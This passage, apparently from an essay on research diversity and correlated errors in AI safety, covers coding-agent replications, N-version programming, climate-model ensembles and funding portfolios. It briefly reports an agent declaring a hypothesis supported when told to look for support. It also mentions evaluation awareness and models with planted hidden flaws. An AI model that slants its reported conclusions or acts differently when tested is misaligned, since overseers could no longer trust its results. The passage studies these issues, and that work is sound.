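The study also predates ChatGPT and covers AI research in general. It measured which topics people wrote about, but researchers working on the same topic can still make different mistakes. There is more direct evidence that safety research groups share models and tools, but nobody seems to have tracked the variety of their methods over time.

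There is a little evidence on whether safety researchers check each other's work. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside red-team study of its central claim. With so small a sample, the true share of papers that do could be as high as 27.8%. Navaie coded the papers alone and was also proposing a code of conduct to fix the problem, although a larger study with a second coder is under way. The measure is also harsh on new papers, whose claims others may not have had time to replicate. Nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations seriously. I read the lack of cited checks as a sign that confirming results earns little credit in the field, which is consistent with a reward for being first, but the study did not measure how often someone checks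 a result later.

### Do AI research agents make studies more alike?

If research groups hand their analysis to the same few AI agents, the groups could converge even without reading each other's papers. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* tested this with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each agent carried out the same study 20 times, with no memory of earlier runs. The question was whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and 73 human teams had already analysed the same data.

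The agents did not settle on one standard analysis. Codex's methods varied about as much as those of a random sample of 20 human teams. Claude Code estimated about 53 statistical models per run, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for the human teams. Both agents' results were mostly close to the human teams' results, and most estimates in all three groups were not clearly different from zero.

Still, there were signs of sameness:

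- Codex used ordinary least squares, the most common way of fitting a straight line to data, in 95% of its runs. It almost never used logit, a standard alternative for yes-or-no outcomes, which Claude Code used in 70% of its runs.
- The agents' research plans were more uniform than people's. Human teams planned between 4 and 21 combinations of outcomes and immigration measures, while every run by either agent planned between 14 and 21.
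- When they combined several survey questions into one scale, both agents departed from the human results in the same direction, perhaps because they chose a more uniform set of questions than people did.

The last of these matters most for correlated errors. Two agents from different companies departed from human practice in the same way, and running 50 models instead of 16 would not reveal this if every model used a similar scale. The departure may not be an error, since the human teams could be the ones who built the scale badly.

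Prompts also contributed to agreement. When the researchers told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, it declared the hypothesis supported in 90% of runs, up from 10%, although the estimates hardly changed. If many groups used the same badly worded prompt, their conclusions could therefore shift together even if their methods stayed varied.

The experiment gave the agents a single social science question and the data, so it can't show whether they would choose the same questions on their own, which is closer to what Messeri and Crockett worry about. It also doesn't show what happens in safety research, where an agent might be testing a model from its own family.

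### What if everyone agrees because the method is good?

Some alignment researchers see convergence in their field as a healthy sign. If people start from very different ideas and end up on the same problem after years of work, the most likely explanation may be that the problem is important. In that case, paying some of them to work on something else would waste their judgement.

Researchers' agreement on an approach is stronger evidence that it is better if they chose it independently. Suppose each researcher has a 60% chance of picking the better of two approaches, and eight out of ten pick A. If they chose independently, and the two approaches looked equally promising beforehand, the odds that A is better are (0.6/0.4)⁶, or about 11 to 1, a probability of 92%. If seven of the eight copied the eighth, there are only three independent choices, one for A and two for B, and the probability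 that A is better falls to 40%.

Researchers' stated reasons for their choices can help separate these cases. Those who work with Llama and Qwen often cite cost and ease of comparison, so the popularity of these models is poor evidence that they represent AI systems well. Sparse autoencoders are harder to classify. Two groups adopted them independently in 2023, which looks like the good kind of convergence, but the method's results were later disappointing. Dasgupta and Maskin note that separate teams often make the same discovery because the knowledge behind it is already public. Teams that haven't copied each other may therefore still share a mistake that comes from this common background.

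Even if everyone agrees that A is the best method, that doesn't settle how many people should work on it. In the four-researcher example, one person has a 40% chance of success with A and a 20% chance with B. All four can correctly believe that A is better, yet the group still does best if one of them works on B. Kitcher makes the same distinction between believing a theory and pursuing it.

The disagreement is then mostly about how bad the neglected methods are, which is difficult to judge before anyone has tried them seriously. Defenders of convergence are right that a method isn't worth trying just because it is different. If B's chance of success were only 8%, moving one researcher to it would lower the group's chance from 64% to 63.2%, no matter how different B was from A.

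## Has deliberate diversity reduced shared errors in other fields?

Models such as Kitcher's show when a group gains by dividing its members among different methods, but they rely on an assumption about how independent those methods are. Researchers in other fields have measured that independence. Software engineers have had separate teams write the same program, climate scientists have compared dozens of climate models, and biomedical researchers have checked published claims against a huge automated experiment. Only the software engineers separated people on purpose, so the other two cases show how much independence a field gets without planning for it.

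### Writing one program many times

In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority output. If three versions each fail on one input in a thousand, independently of each other, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a million.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each write an anti-missile program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that a shared set would not filter out common faults. Knight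 and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced 127 such inputs, so the actual number was about ten times higher. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

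Using students from separate universities did little to prevent shared failures. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 inputs, and one of the California programs failed on all of them too, although the expected overlap would be less than one input if the failures were independent. The students had made the same mistakes in geometry and arithmetic. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which should be either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to debug.

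Eckhardt and Lee had explained in 1985 how isolated teams could fail together, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software*. Some inputs are hard for everyone, which is the idea behind the difficulty model that Salako and Strigini start from. The same idea shows when extra versions help. If a randomly chosen team gets an input wrong with probability θ, a majority vote of three gets it wrong with probability

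3θ² − 2θ³

This is lower than θ when θ is below one half and higher when θ is above it. Voting therefore reduces failures on inputs that most teams get right but increases them on inputs that most teams get wrong. In the 1986 data, no more than 8 of the 27 programs failed on any one input, so voting should have helped.

The table shows how much it helped in the original experiment and in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, which repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. Failure counts are per million inputs, and a vote fails when at least two of the three versions are wrong. The averages for the student programs and both figures for independent versions are calculated from the published counts.

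| | Written by students (1986) | Written by coding agents (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Inputs on which two or more should fail, if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Inputs on which two or more did fail | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures of one version | 702 | 387 |
| Average failures of a three-version vote | 37 | 131 |
| The same, if versions were independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

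Voting made the student programs about 19 times as reliable. If their failures had been independent, it would have made them more than 600 times as reliable, so an engineer who assumed independence would have badly overestimated the system's safety. The extra versions were still very useful. Voting made the coding agents' programs only three times as reliable, and much of that gain came from outvoting one bad version that failed 10,469 times. The other versions averaged about 173 failures each, not far above the 131 for a vote.

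The students logged about 48 hours per program on average, so three programs took about 143. The experiment doesn't show what one student could have achieved by spending all 143 hours on a single version. Hatton reanalysed the data in 1997 and concluded in *N-version Design vs. One Good Version* that several versions are more reliable than one good version and worth the cost in the long run, especially where failure is expensive. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, agree that in the known experiments diverse software was more reliable on average than a single version. But their 2001 review, *Modeling software design diversity*, found no agreement on the size of the gain. The 1986 study was controversial, and Knight and Leveson later published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

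Some engineers use a second version of a program to detect errors instead of to vote on the correct output. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, in which two different programs control the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differ by more than a set amount, the system disconnects and backup procedures take over. The engineers don't need to know which program is right, but this protection, like voting, fails if both make the same mistake.

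### Requiring the teams to differ

Knight and Leveson doubted that engineers could rely on chance to make software versions different. They pointed out that hardware designers look for ways components might fail together and change the designs to prevent it. Forced diversity applies this approach to software. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* contrasts Eckhardt and Lee's model, in which each team chooses how to work, with Littlewood and Miller's later model, in which someone in charge of the whole design makes the teams work differently.

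When two methods are suitably different, inputs that are hard for one may be easy for the other. Suppose half of all inputs test geometry and half test logic. Versions built with method A get 2% of the geometry inputs wrong and every logic input right, while versions built with method B get 2% of the logic inputs wrong and every geometry input right. Every version then fails on 1% of inputs. Two versions that both use A fail together on 0.02% of inputs, twice the 0.01% that independence predicts. A version using A and one using B never fail together. In this sense, forced diversity can do better than independence, as Littlewood puts it in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*.

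Littlewood and Miller (1989) also worked out how best to distribute differences among versions for some systems that need only one version to work. For systems that take a majority vote of three versions, they found no simple rule that avoids assumptions nobody can check in practice. The theory also doesn't identify which differences will matter. *An Empirical Study of the Effectiveness of 'Forcing Diversity'* still treated the effectiveness of requiring such differences as an open question.

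The coding agents show that a plausible requirement for diversity can fail to address the source of shared errors. The researchers had agents from several companies write in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 146 pairs of faulty versions written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of the faulty versions calculated the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them, and changing the programming language did not correct this mistake. Requiring two different ways of solving the geometry might have helped more, but whoever set that requirement would have had to suspect beforehand that the geometry would cause errors.

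A larger experiment compared several kinds of difference. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 AI models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, using three kinds of prompt, one of which asked for unconventional solutions. They then grouped the programs in threes or fives, took a majority vote on each test, and calculated what share of the gain expected from independent failures the vote achieved.

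| What the five programs had in common | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|
| Same model | 24% |
| Same programming language | 37% |
| Same kind of prompt | 42% |
| Any combination | 44% |

Mixing models therefore had the largest effect, and mixing prompts had almost none. Even the mixed groups achieved less than half the possible gain, and using five programs instead of three barely changed this. The baseline treats every test as equally hard, so some of the shortfall may come from differences in difficulty, as Jo and colleagues argued about studies of AI models' errors. Nogueira and colleagues partly addressed this by separately analysing unusual inputs, such as the largest or smallest allowed values, and found that failures overlapped even more on those.

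More independence did not always improve results, though. Errors were more alike in groups of five programs from one model than in groups that mixed models, but the single-model groups were fully correct more often (94% of the time, compared with 91%). This is probably because the strongest models supplied more of the programs that passed an initial screening, so more of the single-model groups came from them.

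### How many climate models are there?

Climate scientists have a similar problem on a larger scale. Research centres around the world build climate models, and the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) mostly used simple averages of their projections. The models came from whichever centres were willing to take part, and nobody had chosen the models to differ from one another.

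Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, asked how many independent models the 24 in that collection amounted to. They mapped each model's errors by comparing its simulation of 35 quantities, including rainfall, cloud cover and wind, with observations from 1979 to 1999. They then removed the part of each map that matched the average error of all the models, and measured how similar the maps were after this removal.

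One of their two methods starts from a table of correlations between every pair of maps. The eigenvalues of this table, λ₁, λ₂ and so on, show how the variation divides among separate patterns. The effective number of models is

M_eff = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

M_eff is 24 when the 24 maps are unrelated, because all the eigenvalues are equal, and 1 when the maps are identical, because only one eigenvalue is above zero.

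This measure gives higher counts than the effective number of independent signals used for AI judges. If every pair of M models has the same correlation ρ, the eigenvalue formula becomes M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ²), whereas the formula for averaged signals has ρ in place of ρ². At a correlation of 0.5, 24 models count as about 3.6 under the first formula and 1.9 under the second. The climate figures are therefore not directly comparable with Kohli's finding that nine AI judges were equivalent to about two independent ones.

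The 24 climate models were equivalent to about 7.5 independent models according to the eigenvalue method, and about 9 according to the other method. The second estimate was based on how widely the correlations between errors at pairs of distant places were scattered. The scatter is greater when there are fewer independent models.

When Pennell and Reichler left the common error in, the eigenvalue method gave an effective number of only three to four models. That lower figure matters more for judging whether the models' average is right, because averaging can't cancel an error all the models share. The higher figures show how varied the models are apart from that error. Even by those measures, a 25th model would have added only 1% to 1.5% more information, compared with about 4% if the models had been independent.

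Shared code explains some of the similarity. Nine pairs of models had strongly correlated errors, and the two models in each pair came from the same centre or shared parts of their code. *Climate model genealogy* (Masson and Knutti, 2011) grouped models by simulated temperature and rainfall and recovered many of these relationships. Models resembled each other if they came from the same institution, used versions of the same atmospheric component, or were successive versions of one model.

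Yet removing six of these related models raised the effective number by less than 10%. Most of the overlap therefore had a more general cause, perhaps similar resolution, numerical methods and approximations for processes too small to simulate. Kohli likewise found that choosing judges from different companies did little to make their errors independent.

Climate scientists have since tried weighting models instead of counting each one equally. A widely used scheme gives model i a weight proportional to

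exp(−Dᵢ² / σ_D²) / (1 + Σⱼ≠ᵢ exp(−Sᵢⱼ² / σ_S²))

Dᵢ is the model's distance from observations, Sᵢⱼ is its distance from model j, and the two σ values set how sharply the weight responds to each. A model gets more weight if it matches the observations and less if other models closely resemble it. Two identical models that resemble no others each get half the weight that one would have had alone, so submitting a copy doesn't increase their combined weight. Someone still has to choose the σ values and decide which observations count, and weighting can't remove an error that all the models share. Simple averages are still used in other cases.

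Overlapping models are still worth having. Reifen and Toumi (2009), in *Climate projections*, found that the error of the average fell as they added models, and that no subset predicted significantly better than the full set. But adding models is an inefficient way to gain independence, because each centre has to build and run a whole model to contribute a small amount of new information. Centres can save work by borrowing another centre's atmospheric component, which is one reason their results are alike.

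### Do diverse communities produce more reliable claims?

Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) examined whether diversity among scientists makes published findings more reliable, which the software and climate modelling cases don't show. Their paper, *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, looked at claims that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene. They compared 51,292 published claims with data from LINCS L1000, an automated programme that had measured the effects of thousands of substances on human cells, and counted a claim as replicated if the effect went in the same direction. The replication rate was 55.6%, only slightly better than the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

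To study communities, Danchev and colleagues narrowed the sample to 2,493 claims that several papers supported and whose effects held up across different conditions in the automated experiment. For each claim, they calculated how much the papers overlapped in authors, methods and references. If one paper uses methods X, Y and Z and another uses W, X and Y, the papers share two of four methods, an overlap of 0.5. The researchers also measured centralisation, meaning how much a few authors dominated the papers on a claim.

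Claims replicated more often when the papers behind them had less in common. The odds ratio was 6.3 for both independence of methods and independence of authors, and 0.36 for centralisation. An odds ratio of 6.3 would raise a 50% chance of replication to 86%. However, these ratios compare the extremes of each scale, and most communities differed by much less.

Papers that shared authors agreed on the direction of an effect 98.9% of the time, compared with 88.9% for papers that didn't. The extra agreement was not a sign of reliability. When only a centralised community had studied a claim, its predicted chance of replicating was about the same whether it had wide support or came from a single paper.

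The evidence for diverse *methods* is weaker than the odds ratio suggests. When Danchev and colleagues put all the factors into one model, centralisation and the amount of published support accounted for most of the other factors' effects. Centralised communities tended to use the same techniques and cite the same research, so the data can't show whether varied methods would have helped if the same few people had used them.

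The causation could also run the other way. A strong effect shows up whichever method a lab uses, so many unconnected labs will find it and publish, while a fragile effect may appear only in the lab that first reported it. The strong effect would then replicate more often regardless of how connected the labs were. Danchev and colleagues adjusted for how much each effect varied between experimental conditions and for the prominence of the journals, but only an experiment that assigned claims to communities at random could rule this explanation out. LINCS L1000 is also a shared instrument, and its biases could favor some claims. The analysis does not apply to the 89% of original claims that appeared in only one paper.

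Decentralisation has a drawback here too. Danchev and colleagues cite research showing that repeated collaborations are more productive than new ones, because people who already know each other spend less time on coordination. Repeated collaborations are also more likely to win funding and be completed. Danchev and colleagues describe a choice between more output and more reliable output, but they didn't measure how much output a field would lose by breaking up its established groups.

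### What AI safety lacks

Researchers in all these cases could count errors because they had something to check results against. Knight and Leveson had a fixed specification and a reference program, Pennell and Reichler had two decades of weather records, and Danchev and colleagues had an experiment run outside the communities they were studying. The coding agents' 81 identical pairs looked diverse until somebody compared their failures with the right answers. AI safety researchers have no such check for their most important questions, so an institute could pay for two very different tests and never learn whether they miss the same dangers.

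Climate science comes closest to this difficulty, because people mainly want climate models to predict a future that nobody has observed. Pennell and Reichler acknowledge that how well models simulate the present climate may have little to do with how well they simulate trends. They still argue that the range of projections is probably too narrow because the models make similar errors. AI safety researchers make the same kind of inference when they extrapolate from questions with known answers.

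Rare disasters are hard to measure even with a perfect specification. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming that failures are independent at the extremely low failure rates life-critical software needs. A million tests reveal little about a failure that happens once in a billion. A safety institute that wants to rule out a rare catastrophic behavior has the same problem, with far fewer tests. Repeating experiments doesn't fully solve this, since the models in *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework* show that a result can be confirmed many times and still be false.

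Evaluation awareness has no counterpart in these fields either, since the climate doesn't change because somebody is measuring it.

The closest equivalent to a reference program is a model in which researchers have planted a hidden flaw. Groups that don't know the flaw can look for it in different ways, and the researchers can count how often every group misses it. This would measure how independent the methods are when used on planted flaws, which may be easier to find than those that arise naturally.

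## What does diversification cost in depth?

When a funder puts money and people into a dissimilar research agenda, the established agendas get less of both. Their progress may slow disproportionately, because some of the tools they depend on are expensive to build and only worth building once. Researchers who use different tools also find it harder to compare results, and a funder who values difference may fund weak ideas.

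### What a shared tool costs

The Gemma Scope collection of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is a well-documented case. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions with different levels of sparsity separately. Training them took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that it took about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B, one of the models the SAEs were meant to interpret. The team also stored about 20 pebibytes of the models' activations, as much data as a million copies of the English Wikipedia.

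For the second, larger release, McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first, and trained over a trillion parameters. Some of the new tools span several layers of a model at once, and with the simplest approach, the computation they require grows with the square of the number of layers. The team had to write special code to make it grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead. The papers on the two releases list only ten and six authors, so compute and engineering skill were probably harder to find than staff, although author lists don't show how long anyone worked.

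Few funders could pay for several rival tools on this scale, but a single SAE is much cheaper. Lieberum and colleagues processed a batch of 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds on eight chips for an SAE with about 131,000 latents. At that speed, training on 8 billion tokens takes about a day, not counting the time needed to generate the activations. In *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, participants in MATS, a mentoring programme for safety researchers, used compute left over at the end of their stay to train a different SAE design on three models. They did not tune the settings much, and they used Gemma models, as Google had.

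Other alternatives need even fewer resources. McDougall and colleagues contrast SAE suites with linear probes and steering vectors (directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior). Both need few resources by comparison. A field can therefore keep using probes alongside SAEs with little extra effort, and researchers used probes to expose the SAEs' weaknesses. "Diversification" can mean anything from maintaining a baseline that needs few resources to building a second Gemma Scope, so anyone arguing about what it requires has to specify which.

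The Gemma Scope papers also show why established agendas become more productive over time. According to Lieberum and colleagues, storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than regenerating them, so each additional SAE trained on the same activations is cheaper than the first. McDougall and colleagues started their multi-layer tools from finished single-layer ones, and their SAEs for chat models from those for the base models. They also used a training technique that fixes some flaws researchers had found in the first release. A new agenda has no such earlier work of its own to build on.

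### Scarce mentors and results nobody can compare

Experienced people are harder to share than data. In an interview with Neel Nanda, an unusually active mentor, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated that he had mentored about 50 people in four years, and that about seven of them now do important work at frontier AI companies. Wiblin, the interviewer, writes that the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. A neglected agenda may have no experienced researcher to train newcomers, and moving one from another agenda would slow that agenda.

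The loss may be small if the new agenda is close to the old one. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how Nanda's team moved from trying to reverse-engineer models to work that it can test on practical tasks. Much of the team's expertise presumably carried over. An interpretability researcher who switched to designing a debate between AI systems would probably have more to learn.

Diversification also makes results harder to compare. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) proposes a new way of training SAEs and compares the results with Gemma Scope on 113 classification tasks, apparently the ones Kantamneni and colleagues assembled. The decoders of the selected new SAEs were trained on about 50 million tokens, whereas Gemma Scope's SAEs were trained on between 4 and 16 billion. Without published weights and tasks, the researchers would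 have had to train a strong baseline themselves or compare their method with a weaker one.

Suppose five groups each develop a method. If they all use one benchmark, five evaluations are enough to rank the methods. If each group builds its own benchmark, nobody can rank the methods until someone runs each one on the other four benchmarks, which takes 20 more evaluations. However, a method that wins on all five benchmarks has passed a much stronger test than a method that wins on one.

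A shared score is also useful only if it measures the right thing. Lieberum and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had not agreed on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality, and later audits found serious faults in the common measures. Giving up a bad score would do the field little harm compared with losing the models, data and published weights that let critics check each other's work.

### One agenda or two?

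Splitting money between research agendas can be worthwhile even if it makes each one less likely to succeed. Suppose a funder has ten units to spend. An agenda that gets all ten has a 40% chance of producing a safety method that works, and one that gets five has a 30% chance. If the funder splits the money between two agendas whose outcomes are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 51%.

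The agendas may share a weakness, however. With a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the chance of at least one success is

P(at least one) = 0.51 − 0.21ρ

The chance that at least one agenda succeeds falls to 40%, the same as for a single agenda, when the correlation between the two, ρ, is about 0.52. Two agendas can be correlated even if their methods have nothing in common. For example, both might depend on labs being willing to adopt a safer but more expensive system. If labs are willing 60% of the time, and each agenda then independently succeeds half the time, each still has a 30% chance, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.6 × 0.75 = 45% instead of 51%. In that case, paying someone to work on adoption may do more good than funding a third method.

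The answer also depends on how much the agendas lose when the funder halves their budgets. If each has only a 10% chance with five units, splitting the money gives a 19% chance when they are independent, and at most 20% even if they never succeed together, so concentrating the money is much better. Independent agendas break even at a chance of about 22.5% each. An agenda would have that chance if every unit paid for a separate attempt with the same odds, because dividing the attempts between two agendas would then make no difference. Splitting is better if the later units add less than they would in that case, perhaps because the whole agenda rests on an assumption that money can't fix, and worse if they add more, for instance because the first few units only pay for setting up.

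A second agenda can be worth funding even if it is less likely to succeed than the first. If the first has a 30% chance of success with half the money, an independent second agenda should get the other half if its own chance is above about 14%. Below that, splitting the money adds variety but lowers the overall chance of success. This is a real risk because reviewers can tell that a proposal is unusual much more easily than they can tell whether its chance of success is 20% or 5%.

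So far, we have assumed that only one agenda needs to succeed. The table shows how the comparison changes if both must succeed, or if each success removes a separate part of the risk.

| What the field needs | All ten units on one agenda | Split, independent | Split, ρ ≈ 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one success | 40% | 51% | 40% |
| Both successes | 0% | 9% | 20% |
| As many successes as possible (average number) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

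Correlation helps when the field needs both agendas to succeed, because it makes them more likely to succeed together. This would be the case if one agenda made models safe and the other checked that they were. The zero in the table assumes that the unfunded agenda achieves nothing and that nobody else pays for it. When each success counts separately, correlation doesn't affect the average. A funder who wants uncorrelated agendas is therefore assuming that they are substitutes, so that one can take over where another fails.

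### Does a small field need a portfolio?

*Pragmatic AI Safety*, a 2022 series of forum posts, argues for a broad portfolio of research. It says that an individual often does best to specialise in one promising approach, but that if everyone does this and their judgements are similar, the field ends up concentrated in a few areas, with no alternatives if those fail. The series compares this to an investor who puts everything into one asset. It also argues that safety depends on many factors that multiply, including the cost of a safe system and the attitudes of the lab that builds it, so neglecting one factor can cancel progress on the others. It doesn't recommend funding everything, and warns that some ideas may do nothing to reduce the risk of catastrophe, however well they fit into a portfolio.

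A commenter who works on interpretability rejected the comparison with investing. Investors diversify because they will accept a lower average return to reduce variance, the commenter argued, but someone trying to prevent a catastrophe should care only about the probability that it happens. This is a good objection to the analogy but not to diversification, which can improve the odds of preventing a catastrophe. In the example above, splitting the money raises the chance of success from 40% to 51%.

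The commenter's other points are about how much each additional person adds. Research is very hard for someone working alone, so the first few people to join an agenda probably make each other more productive. Later additions help less, but safety research is so small compared with the rest of machine learning that it isn't obvious when this starts. To see why the size of the field matters, suppose an agenda's chance of success with x units of funding is

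p(x) = 0.45x² / (x² + 12.5)

This curve gives the same 30% for five units and 40% for ten. It rises slowly at first, then quickly. It never exceeds 45% because the agenda may be wrong.

| Total funding | One agenda | Two independent agendas |
|---|---|---|
| 4 units | 25% | 21% |
| 10 units | 40% | 51% |
| 20 units | 44% | 64% |

With these made-up numbers, a field should concentrate until it reaches just under six units and diversify beyond that. Nobody seems to have estimated where any real safety agenda lies on such a curve. Interpretability has hundreds of researchers, so it is presumably past the stage at which people work alone and could probably spare some of them. But the agendas they would join are still at that stage, which suggests moving a group to one new agenda instead of sending one person to each of ten.

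Comparative advantage is another reason against moving people. The commenter reported being much more productive at interpretability than at anything else they had tried. Suppose that people who switch achieve half as much in their new agenda. The five units spent there then count as only 2.5, and that agenda's chance of success falls to 15%. The chance that at least one of the two agendas succeeds is then 40.5%, which removes almost all the benefit of splitting. A funder can avoid some of this loss by letting established researchers stay where they are and steering newcomers and new money towards the neglected agenda, although newcomers need mentors.

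Finally, the commenter suggested that alignment work may reduce the risk only once it is fully mature, and that maturity is very hard to reach. That would justify putting all the work into the kind of AI that seems most likely to arrive. This situation resembles the case in which half the funding leaves each agenda with a 10% chance. The claim is plausible for a complete solution to alignment but much less plausible for tests and monitors, since an imperfect monitor can still catch some bad behavior.

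The two sides disagree less than this suggests. The commenter thought a diverse portfolio was probably, but not obviously, right on balance because of what the field would learn from it. A second made-up example shows how valuable that learning could be. Suppose each of two agendas has an independent 50% chance of being workable, and a workable one succeeds 80% of the time with ten units of funding, or 75% with eight. Giving all ten units to one agenda from the start succeeds 40% of the time. If the funder first spends one unit on each and finds out which are workable, there is a 75% chance that at least one is, so putting the other eight units into a workable one succeeds 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 56% of the time. If the funder learns nothing from the trials, the chance of success is 37.5%. The trials therefore raise the chance of success by about 16 percentage points if they are informative and lower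 it by only 2.5 if they are not.

The series' own example of a bad allocation shows how hard it is to learn such things. It criticises safety researchers for putting a very large part of their effort into reinforcement learning, because they thought it was the more general problem, while giving little attention to the methods that produced today's language models. But *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* recalls that reinforcement learning then went almost overnight from "deeply unfashionable" to the most popular topic in 2022. The early safety researchers may still have concentrated too much on it, but a funder who stopped supporting it while it was unfashionable would have made the opposite mistake.

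### What if there is little time?

Some researchers expect dangerously capable AI within a few years, and the best balance between depth and diversification may depend on whether they are right. If progress depends on people multiplied by years, halving the time has the same effect as halving the budget. In the example, a funder with five units instead of ten should put them all into one agenda, which has a 30% chance of success, because two agendas would have a combined chance of 28%. An agenda that needs five years of groundwork is also worth nothing if only three years remain.

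New agendas may also grow too slowly. *Pragmatic AI Safety* says that research without an established framework doesn't scale well to many researchers, so a funder can't make up for lost years by hiring. If powerful AI arrives soon, it will probably resemble today's language models, which removes one reason to study very different systems. That reason is stronger if powerful AI is a decade away. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes several topics that moved from the edge of AI research to its centre in about a decade.

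But short timelines also make a shared mistake more harmful. A delay like the year and a half before the first prominent negative results on SAEs would use up half the time of a field with three years to work, while a field with twenty could recover. Researchers with little time also can't try one agenda, see it fail and then start another, so any alternative has to be under way already. Similarly, a field doesn't need to settle questions such as whether AI will improve gradually or suddenly if it already has work under way for both possibilities.

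These arguments favor different kinds of diversity. Expecting short timelines is a good reason not to start a large research programme that needs new infrastructure and many years. It is a much weaker reason to drop a second kind of test, or a rival method that already works and needs few resources, because either could expose a shared error within months. The case for more ambitious alternatives is strongest if timelines are long, because they would have time to mature.

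### Sharing tools without sharing assumptions

Researchers can avoid some of the loss of depth by sharing the parts that take the most resources to build and varying the rest. Besides the SAEs from McDougall and colleagues, the Neuronpedia website hosts tools for tracing a model's internal computations, steering its behavior, and describing its activations in ordinary language. These methods rest on somewhat different assumptions, but their developers don't each have to build a new website to reach users.

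Labs could also share stored activations. Lieberum and colleagues built servers that let many training runs read the same activations at once. If a lab gave outside teams access to such a store, a team with a rival to SAEs could train it there without generating the activations again. Test sets with known answers are worth sharing across methods too, provided researchers keep checking and replacing them.

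Ten methods that all read activations from Gemma 2 would still share any error caused by a quirk of that model. Repeating only the most important results on a second model family would catch many such errors, and takes much less work than building a complete set of tools for that family. It would not test an assumption that all ten methods share, such as the idea that a model represents concepts as directions in its activations. Only a method that doesn't rely on this assumption could test it, and such a method may be able to reuse very little of the other methods' shared tools.

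Klinger and colleagues give a reason to keep some of these outsiders even when they are losing. They write that many researchers think ideas from older AI traditions could overcome some of deep learning's weaknesses, and a uniform field has fewer ideas to combine. The portfolio calculations leave out this benefit because they treat each agenda as succeeding or failing by itself. They also leave out the risk that an agenda with only a handful of isolated people will not develop its ideas far enough for anyone to borrow.

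## How could funders back dissimilar research agendas?

One couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, will probably supply more than half of the philanthropic money for AI safety in 2026. They give most of it through Coefficient Giving, so its choices shape the range of research more than any other philanthropy's. Several other funders have looked for new approaches, and their experience suggests that dissimilar agendas need more than money.

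### Who pays

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) has the most complete public figures on AI safety funding, which cover policy and training as well as research. Manifund is itself a small funder, and it describes many of the figures as best guesses.

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) | Share of 2026 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | 54% |
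| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | 11% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 64 | 3% |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | 2% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | 2% |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 | 3% |

The shares are calculated from Manifund's estimates, which add up to about $1.85 billion and count some money twice because funders also give through each other. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is especially uncertain. The foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", a programme that also covers biosecurity and young people's use of AI. By 1 November the foundation had not published a list of recipients.

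Most of the 13 funders are small. The formula climate scientists use to count effective models can also count effective funders if the amounts given replace the eigenvalues. It gives about 1.8 effective funders for 2025 and 3.0 for 2026, whereas 13 equal funders would count as 13. Even the higher figure overstates their independence, because Moskovitz is also funding $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round.

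Coefficient has grown very quickly. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and training in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone. (Manifund's higher figure for 2025 adds up two whole funds.)

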